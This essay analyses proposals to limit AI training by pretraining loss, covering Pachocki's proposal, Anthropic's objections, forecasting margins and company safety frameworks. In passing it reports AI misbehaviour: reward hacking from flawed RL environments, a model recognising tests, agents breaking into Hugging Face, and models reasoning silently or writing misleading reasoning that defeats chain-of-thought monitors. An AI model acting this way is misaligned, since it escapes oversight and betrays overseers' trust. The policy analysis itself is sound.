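Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. He thinks most other AI methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. He therefore wants companies to compare their models by log-perplexity, which is the same as loss. He acknowledges that the published figures help OpenAI's competitors, but considers the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

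The table matches losses to abilities. The first four rows follow KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German summary of Pachocki's post. The third column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Probability of the correct token | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
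| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in the last range, but says "I don't know what those capabilities will be" in a passage quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He adds that developers may not be testing for these capabilities today.

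Pachocki's sense of urgency comes from results in mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring will keep up.

He proposes that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The industry would then set another limit and another milestone.

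Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not give a value or start date for the first limit. Several OpenAI employees also told critics that the company was not making a specific proposal yet. Most of the debate has therefore been about the simplest version, a ban on training any model below a certain loss.

### A limit on something developers can forecast

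Before training, nobody can reliably tell whether a planned model will exceed a cap on hacking ability. A limit on loss mostly avoids this problem. Suppose the limit is 0.70. A developer could comply as follows:

1. Train small models on the planned data and extrapolate their loss to larger sizes.
2. Choose a size and an amount of text that should bring the final loss to about 0.71.
3. Measure the loss throughout the run, and stop early if it falls faster than expected.

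OpenAI used much smaller runs to forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, and Gadre's team forecast loss to within 0.7%. At a loss of 0.70, a 0.7% error would be about 0.005, which is small compared with the difference in loss between GPT-4 and the models of 2026.

The third step is also an advantage over a cap on the finished model's abilities, many of which appear only in post-training. It takes some care, because loss usually drops further when developers lower the learning rate at the end of a run. A developer who waited until the loss reached 0.70 and then finished the run normally would end with a loss below the limit.

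Under a limit on training loss, whoever chooses the limit, rather than the developer, faces the unpredictable part of the problem, which is what abilities a model will have at a given loss. Pachocki's chart matched abilities to losses after OpenAI had trained and tested the models. Yudkowsky responded to the chart by remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would come at which loss. A commenter made the same complaint about GPT-3 in a 2021 discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, pointing out that its perplexity on a standard test text had given no indication of the many tasks it turned out to be able to do.

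A loss limit of 0.70 is too late if a dangerous ability arrives at 0.72, and it stops useful models for no benefit if the ability arrives at 0.60. Pachocki's partial answer is to make further progress depend on monitoring, so that people have better tools before the next surprise. This is a sensible reason to pause at some point, but the limit isn't a capability cap in the usual sense, because nobody can say which ability it would prevent.

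### The four weaknesses that Pachocki names

The first weakness Pachocki himself lists is that losses are hard to compare between companies, because each company measures loss on its own data and splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 100 nats. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look much closer to a naive limit. Dividing the penalty by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need a common test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could produce one fairly easily.

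The second weakness is that loss does not directly measure what a model can do. A limit is useful only if falling loss leads to new abilities, and a regulator can't work out what a loss of 0.75 means for computer security without testing a model.

Third, loss misses improvements made after pretraining, such as training a model to reason step by step.

Finally, nobody knows where the floor is, and the conflicting fits to Hoffmann's data show how hard a floor is to estimate. Lowering the loss on OpenAI's code from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.65, but only 13% if it were 0.30. Small improvements in loss near the floor could therefore correspond to large gains in ability.

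Larsen and colleagues consider the second and fourth weaknesses minor because they think companies should slow down now, whatever abilities come next. Those weaknesses are harder to dismiss for someone who wants a cap only on particular dangers.

### Is the loss really falling faster?

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and that the large improvement began with GPT-5.3.

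OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November with a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half. A line fitted to less than a year of data is weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, the industry has little time to agree on a first limit in this range.

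According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data. He also mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If GPT-4o splits code into fewer and longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and GPT-4o's loss would look too high compared with GPT-4's. The flat period could then hide some progress, but this would not by itself explain the steep fall in 2026.

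Ord has also objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, and that developers now train their models more heavily on code. Ivanov examined this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models. He calculated each base model's loss on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three results correlated strongly, which suggests that the choice of code matters less than Ord feared. But none of the models were OpenAI's, and OpenAI's codebase may be unusual.

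The data also leaves out training compute, which a forecaster would most like to know. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) is struck by how well loss still tracks people's impression of real-world performance, but he would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead of date. Without compute figures, outsiders can't separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods, or check whether a scaling law fitted in 2025 would have predicted the faster fall in loss.

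The speed at which training loss falls has been a poor guide to how fast capabilities improve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Developers were turning to reinforcement learning and reasoning models around that time, and OpenAI's loss was barely changing. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began falling several times faster, but METR found no acceleration of that size in the index.

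### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and explained why he would not base a limit on loss alone. He values loss for forecasting a pretrained model's strength. His main objection is that loss does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI's models provide the clearest evidence.

The table gives each model's loss and its score on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's charts. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) give the same figures for most of these models, apart from rounding.

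| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The Claude losses are much lower because Anthropic uses different data and units.

Any loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. A limit of 140 on the index would have allowed GPT-4.5 and forbidden both o1 and o3.

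The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 16 months of progress at Epoch AI's frontier trend of 16.6 points a year, if Anthropic's version of the index has a similar scale. Of the two models that OpenAI had not trained to reason at length, the one with the lower loss, GPT-4.5, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. But a line through those two models' losses and scores would have predicted about 128 for o3, which is 21 points too low.

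The problem extends to hacking. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, but GPT-4.5 failed nearly all of OpenAI's professional-level hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 was ahead of Epoch AI's trend for hacking. Pachocki associates cybersecurity, among other abilities, with losses below 0.8, but models evidently gained much of that ability at higher losses.

Faisal quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a low loss will probably be at least fairly capable, but a model with a higher loss may be more capable still. A cap needs an upper bound. Pachocki can fairly reply that he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", but for models like o3 the limits would then have to rely mostly on those other measurements.

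### Where loss still works

Kaplan's charts also contain evidence for using loss. The table shows Anthropic's models from June 2026 onwards, including three unreleased ones.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
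| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A straight line fitted to the losses and scores of the first six models predicts a score of about 185 for the November model, which scored 186.3. Models with lower loss scored higher, except that the August internal model scored slightly worse than Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss.

The line soon becomes inaccurate outside this period. From their loss, it predicts a score of 157 for the three Sonnet models, but they scored between 130 and 140.5. Anthropic was presumably improving its post-training throughout 2026, so some of the rise in scores along the line may have come from post-training rather than loss. Loss therefore seems useful for forecasting only the overall strength of a company's next model from its last few, as long as post-training continues to improve at about the same pace.

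Loss also looks better than compute as a basis for a limit, because a loss limit would account for better pretraining algorithms, which lower the loss but don't count toward a compute limit. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some of the most capable, with less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many with far less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for a frontier model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so much that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single run.

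### Making the number worse on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could evade the limit by raising a model's measured loss while leaving it about as capable after reinforcement learning. They could do this by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of training, adding a second training objective, training the model by a method other than predicting the next token, or letting the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data.

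Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because the penalty for a token grows without limit as the probability the model gives it approaches zero. Auditors would notice that at once. Lowering the probability of one harmless token to 10^−20 would be less obvious. If this token makes up 0.1% of the test text, each appearance adds 46 nats to the total loss, and the average loss rises by about 0.046. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then appear to have a loss of about 0.75.

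Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and inspect the data. The auditors could also briefly train the model further to bring out anything the company had hidden. With the altered token, a little ordinary training should be enough. Cases where the company has a legitimate reason for its choice are harder. For example, a developer that chose the stronger weight decay from the experiments by Han's team would be improving its product while also moving away from the limit.

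Kaplan's best point here is that a company can raise its pretraining loss at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

Zach Stein-Perlman agreed in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that companies could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages the result on a particular dataset. The two positions are compatible. A binding limit would give companies a reason to report a high loss. They currently have none, so they probably haven't inflated the figures published so far.

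### Would companies turn to riskier training?

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If an environment's reward is flawed, intense training can teach the model to pursue the reward instead of the intended goal. Kaplan reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

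He cites automated audits of four models, all post-trained in the same period, as evidence that larger base models can be safer. A lower audit score means less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved well. The comparison doesn't test the trade-off directly. To do that, Anthropic would have to take a small base model, apply enough reinforcement learning to make it as capable as Fable 5.2, and audit both models.

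Some evidence on the other side concerns the monitoring that Pachocki wants to protect. Twelve days before his proposal, Pachocki (2026) and a large OpenAI team reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that base models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it out, which a monitor that reads the written reasoning would miss. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between loss and unwritten reasoning, and asks all frontier companies to publish how their models' unwritten reasoning changes with loss.

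This is the best argument for using loss in particular. Loss seems to be a fairly good guide to unwritten reasoning, the ability that would defeat today's monitors, though it is a poor guide to hacking ability across different kinds of post-training. It is still an imperfect guide to unwritten reasoning because, according to both sources, changes in architecture can also improve that ability.

The same OpenAI study also partly supports Kaplan. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which would also weaken monitoring. A company that responded to a loss limit with more reinforcement learning might therefore keep its models from reasoning silently but teach them to write misleading reasoning. The team warns that both measures only imperfectly indicate how well people can monitor a model.

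Kaplan accepts that stronger pretraining may leave more of a model's reasoning hidden, but replies that pretraining also improves the models used as monitors. He thinks restricting pretraining but not reinforcement learning is the greater risk. The published data can't settle this, because nobody has compared equally capable models that gained their ability mainly through pretraining with those that gained it mainly through reinforcement learning.

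### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov's data on 19 models allow a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a loss limit. The models range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

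At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0), while the best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% range 35% to 75%), so a limit that froze loss would at most have halved the speed of progress.

"At most" matters because companies would probably react to a limit. The developers in Ivanov's data could improve both pretraining and post-training. If they could improve only post-training, they would put more money and staff into it, and scores at a fixed loss could rise faster than 6.9 points a year. Ivanov also doesn't know whether the result applies to the private models of OpenAI and Anthropic. But even at the measured rate, if a loss limit were chosen to keep models 10 points below a dangerous level, models could reach that level after about 17 months.

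Larsen and colleagues, who work on the AI Futures Project, still think a loss limit would be good on balance, though not as good as other ways of slowing AI. They find it plausible that existing base models are strong enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter AI despite the limit. They don't see this as a reason to reject the limit, since companies could add rules on post-training later.

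Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If a company then broke the limit, or regulators relaxed it, the company's next model could gain most of the delayed progress at once. A company outside the agreement could also get the methods through theft or leaks. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms too. They accept that nearly every way of slowing AI lets some unused progress build up, but argue that a temporary delay can still be worthwhile if people use the time well.

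### What the critics would limit instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track overall ability after post-training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check models that outsiders can't otherwise test. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

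These measures would have caught o3, but the first two can only be used on a model that already exists, so they have the usual problems of checking late. Kaplan would combine his measures with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies keep a new frontier model out of AI research for a set number of days after training. This would give evaluators time to test the new model before it could help build a stronger one, but it would not stop the company from making the new model.

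In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra calls perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for pacing AI. Stein-Perlman thinks that restricting which models companies may build is the wrong approach, because research continues in the meantime and nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He prefers to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Davidmanheim would stop all training until there are agreed rules.

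In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a limit on research computing could work. Companies would log every computing job and publish the share that goes to improving AI capabilities. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They estimate that auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. A regulator could enforce such a rule without forecasting any model's abilities or loss. But the rule would limit only the speed of research, so a company could still build a model of any strength given enough time.

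## How a limit could allow for forecasting error

A capability cap needs forecasts, but they may not have to be accurate. A regulator only needs to know that a planned model will almost certainly score below the cap on a hazard test, not what the score will be. Suppose the cap is 50%, and a company whose current model scores 10% wants to train another with the same data and methods and half the compute. The regulator can approve the run even though nobody can say whether the new model will score 4% or 9%.

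To enforce a capability cap, regulators need a bound on how far results could rise above forecasts, and a known chance that the bound will hold. This is easier to achieve than accuracy, because a forecast that is much too high doesn't lead to a breach of the cap. Regulators could keep a safety margin below the cap, require tests of partly trained models and stop runs that come too close, or allow only small increases in scale between full evaluations. All of these still depend on a forecast, though tests during training and small increases in scale reduce how far it has to extrapolate.

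### A margin below the cap

The numbers in this example are invented. The cap is 50% on a hazard test, and developers' past forecasts for that test missed by 7 points on average, in one direction or the other. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the regulator can work out the highest acceptable forecast:

1. In a normal distribution, the mean absolute error is 0.798 times the standard deviation. The standard deviation is therefore 7/0.798, or about 8.8 points.
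2. In 95% of cases, the result will be less than 1.645 standard deviations (14.4 points) above the forecast. For 95% confidence, a developer may start a run only if the forecast is at most about 35%.
3. For 99% confidence, the margin is 2.326 standard deviations, or 20.4 points, so the forecast may be at most about 30%.

The margin blocks many harmless models. A model with a forecast of 40% would have an 87% chance of staying below the cap, but neither rule would let the developer train it. How much scale the developer gives up depends on how fast the ability grows with compute. On the S-curve used earlier, where each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the logarithm of the odds, going from 30% to 50% takes about 2.7 times as much compute. A developer would have to give up that much scale for 99% confidence, which seems a moderate sacrifice if the hazard is grave.

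These confidence levels apply to a single run planned exactly at the limit. If companies planned twenty such runs in a year and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one model exceeded the cap would be 64% under the 95% rule and 18% under the 99% rule.

A regulator would also struggle to confirm the 99% figure from experience. Without assuming how the errors are distributed, it would need to see about 300 runs with no overshoot to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs exceed the cap. Developers train only a few frontier models a year, so in practice the figure depends on the assumption that errors are normally distributed.

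### How the margin can fail

Errors often have heavy tails, so very large misses are more common than under a normal distribution. The table compares that distribution with a standard heavy-tailed one, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. Both have a mean absolute error of 7 points.

| Chance of staying below the cap | Highest forecast allowed, normal errors | Highest forecast allowed, heavy-tailed errors |
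|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35.6% | 35.1% |
| 99% | 29.6% | 21.2% |
| 99.9% | 22.9% | None is low enough |

The two columns hardly differ at 95%, so a regulator with a short record could easily mistake one kind of error for the other. If the errors were heavy-tailed and the regulator used the 30% limit, about one run in 40 would exceed the cap instead of one in 100.

Real forecasts give some reason to worry about this. Bhagia's team missed by 4 points on average. If errors of that size were normally distributed, a result would be 10 or more points above forecast about once in 44 times. That happened in three of the team's 16 forecasts, though the 16 were not independent, so this is weak evidence about how often large errors occur. The forecasts were also almost 3 points too low on average, and a regulator would have to add any such bias to the margin.

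Developers could also make the record misleading by choosing which forecasts to submit. In the normal example, a plan that would produce a score of 55% has only a 1.3% chance of getting a forecast low enough for the 95% rule. If a developer has ten such plans, with independent errors, and submits the one with the lowest forecast, the chance that it satisfies the rule is about 13%. This can happen without dishonesty, because anyone who searches for plans that satisfy the rule will tend to find the ones whose forecasts are too low.

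A sudden jump in ability is a more basic problem. Suppose that 3% of models trained at a given scale acquire the hazardous ability and score 80%, while small models trained the same way show no sign of it. The forecast score might be 5%, far below any of the limits above, and the chance of exceeding the cap would still be 3%. Training a smaller model might reduce that chance, but the regulator could not tell by how much without forecasting the jump itself.

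Post-training can use up the margin even without a jump. Suppose the 7-point error comes from forecasts of base models, and post-training then adds 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the two uncertainties are independent, their combined standard deviation is 13.3 points. The 99% margin grows to 46 points, so a developer could train only models whose base version is forecast to score 4% or less. The size of the gain may also be unknown. Better software added 29 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on repairing code, which is more than the 99% margin in the original example.

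A developer could avoid some of this by forecasting the finished model directly. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang's team found that larger base models often scored lower than smaller ones, while the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. Compute may therefore predict what developers can get out of a model better than it predicts what the base model does unaided. But Zvi argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no testing team can bring out everything that people on the internet eventually will, so whoever sets the thresholds has to assume that others will get more out of the model.

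### Testing partly trained models

A regulator could let a training run start based on a rough forecast, require capability tests at fixed points during training, and order the developer to stop if a score is too high. After each test, the developer would then have to forecast only how much the remaining training will add to the model's capabilities.

Suppose that in earlier runs, finished models scored 12 points higher than their halfway versions on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If errors are normally distributed and the cap is again 50%, 99% confidence requires a margin of 12 points for the expected gain plus 11.6 for uncertainty. The developer would then have to stop if the halfway version scored more than about 26%. The test also adds some noise. On a test with 100 independent tasks, a model with a true success rate of 26% would often score 4 points higher or lower by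 luck.

The main objection is that tests of partly trained models underestimate the finished model's capabilities, because post-training and the final drop in the learning rate are still to come. For example, a rule based on the raw scores of Claude Mythos Preview's early checkpoint would have missed over half of the model's jump in hacking ability.

There are several replies:

- The developer can make a copy of the partly trained model, lower the copy's learning rate, give it a short course of post-training, and test the result. This shows much more of what the model could become, at a fraction of the cost of finishing the run.
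- It can fine-tune the copy on examples of the hazardous task, as Snell's team did with other tasks, to look for an ability that is close to appearing.
- It can record how much earlier models gained after the same point, and set the stopping line accordingly.
- It can keep testing during reinforcement learning, when the model already works as an agent and the tests resemble real use.

The copy deals fairly well with the learning rate, but a short course of post-training can't reproduce months of reinforcement learning. Records of earlier runs don't help much if the next run uses a new method. The last reply therefore seems the most important. If reinforcement learning produces most of a hazardous ability, the tests have to take place during that stage, and a good result at the end of pretraining should permit only the next part of the run.

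Testers can also underestimate the capabilities of the version they are testing. In the update log for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations in its first year under the policy lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but a stopping rule would require testers to use those techniques at every test point.

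Stopping a training run is technically feasible. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes monitoring that OpenAI introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning with tools for OpenAI's stronger models. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored.

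This system looks for dangerous behaviour. A cap on ability would need a different trigger, because a model can become much better at hacking without behaving dangerously during training. The threshold for stopping would also have to account for what the developer does afterwards. A model that scores 30% halfway through training is below a cap of 50%, but further post-training could take it over.

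### Small steps between full tests

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests at each fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, whichever came first. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation and the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company uses three times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

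The policy also had a safety buffer. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary comparing the two companies' policies, quotes Anthropic's aim of designing tests to "trigger at slightly lower capability levels" than the ones it worried about. The buffer was meant to ensure that a model that barely passed the tests would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The company would test again after a fourfold increase, which left a factor of 1.5 for error.

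Such a rule can apply within a run. If a new model will use ten times the effective compute of the last one that the developer fully tested, the developer has to stop and test when the run is 40% complete.

Turning a step into a test score still requires a forecast of how fast the ability grows. On the S-curve from the margin example, a model that scores 23% will reach 50% after a fourfold increase, so a developer could take a full step only from a score below 23%. A sixfold buffer would require a score below 17%. If the curve were twice as steep, a model could go from 8% to 50% in one fourfold step. The developer can estimate the steepness from smaller models only if those models show some of the ability.

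*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* objects that fourfold steps in compute between tests may be too large. In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so some other ability might change the risks over a threefold increase or less. The arithmetic supports this objection, because at least one test must fall within any fivefold range, but a threefold range could lie entirely between two tests. If the threefold range is equally likely to begin anywhere on a logarithmic scale, this happens about 21% of the time. The developer would then find the complete ability at the next test without having seen it emerge.

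Smaller steps would help, but they require more frequent tests, which can be less thorough. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month interval pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months of accumulated post-training improvements and kept the fourfold rule. It also dropped the sixfold buffer as a fixed requirement and asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results.

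Anthropic had promised a specific margin, or buffer, and had full access to its own models. Yet it admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later. Its difficulty bears directly on whether developers can forecast well enough for a cap.

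Steps measured in training compute also miss some improvements. OpenAI noted in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it could now improve models without major new training runs. Caputo points out that the EU's threshold refers to the cumulative compute used for training, a phrase that lawyers would have to stretch quite far to cover gains from reasoning models. A stepwise rule would therefore need a second trigger, such as elapsed time or a new post-training method, and a separate check before anyone gives an existing model more computation per question.

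### What the companies have promised

None of the leading companies has adopted a capability cap. Their safety frameworks define thresholds, usually for chemical and biological weapons, hacking and AI research, and specify the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features the policies share. Companies commit to stop if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. Such a rule can stop a training run before it starts if the company has to act on a forecast, and the frameworks differ on whether it does.

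Anthropic's earlier policy obliged the company to wait if it expected a planned model to cross a capability threshold and the safeguards were not ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed it not to train models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the company informally predicted whether a model would cross a threshold before the next round of tests.

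Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force from July promises risk reports every three to six months, and further analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It promises to delay development only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors and concern models that could largely automate AI research:

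- Anthropic has such a model or will "imminently" develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can already make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

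A forecast of dangerous ability can therefore still oblige Anthropic to stop a run, since "imminently" refers to a model that may not exist yet, but only if the company also has the required evidence about its rivals. Anthropic adds that it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. It says it made the change because if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. That is a reasonable argument for a rule that binds every developer.

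The threshold for automated research can itself depend on a forecast, because one way to reach it is for the company to "observe or expect" that overall AI progress will double in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling that speed would mean 81-fold growth in a year. Anthropic concedes that this threshold has been hard to define.

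OpenAI put more emphasis on forecasting at first. Its original framework (OpenAI, 2023) set out to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines two capability levels, High and Critical. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before deployment, and models that reach Critical also need them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, notes that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models. The levels apply to abilities a model has reached, so a forecast for a planned model does not trigger the safeguard requirements.

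OpenAI had to apply the Critical level in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of tests on Astra, a model still in development, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release next. It was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until smaller ones had produced more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Neither announcement contains a forecast of Astra's ability made before its training.

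In this case, a developer delayed a large run because of what it had learned from existing models, much as a stepwise rule would require. But OpenAI delayed the run voluntarily, to improve its safeguards rather than to limit ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached Critical, and the company then released it as GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026). A cap at that level would have barred OpenAI from even keeping the model.

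By then OpenAI was already replacing the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document the case for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

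*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure, which also covers starting a run. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the technical case, and the team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. It does not have to include a prediction of the model's capabilities, though a reviewer could veto the run because of a worrying forecast. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when the news report came out.

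OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in the EU and California. The risk assessments in it apply to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally, so they begin after the decision to train.

Google DeepMind relies on early-warning evaluations, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical capability level. In its first framework, the company committed to pausing further development or deployment if a model reached the warning threshold before safeguards were ready, or to taking other steps such as more precise tests. Google DeepMind (2025) still describes applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, the company added tracked capability levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the update, these trigger an assessment when risks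 become significant but are still below critical. Early-warning evaluations and tracked levels both work like a margin below a threshold. Under the original rule, an existing model's test result could delay the next training run, but a forecast for a run that had not started would not.

METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies with less advanced models, contains the clearest request for a forecast from compute. A company that adopts it sets deliberately low thresholds on simple tests and develops scaling laws to predict how much training compute would take its models past them. Stricter measures apply once a model reaches the thresholds. The prediction gives the company time to prepare those measures but does not stop the training run.

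### The EU code of practice

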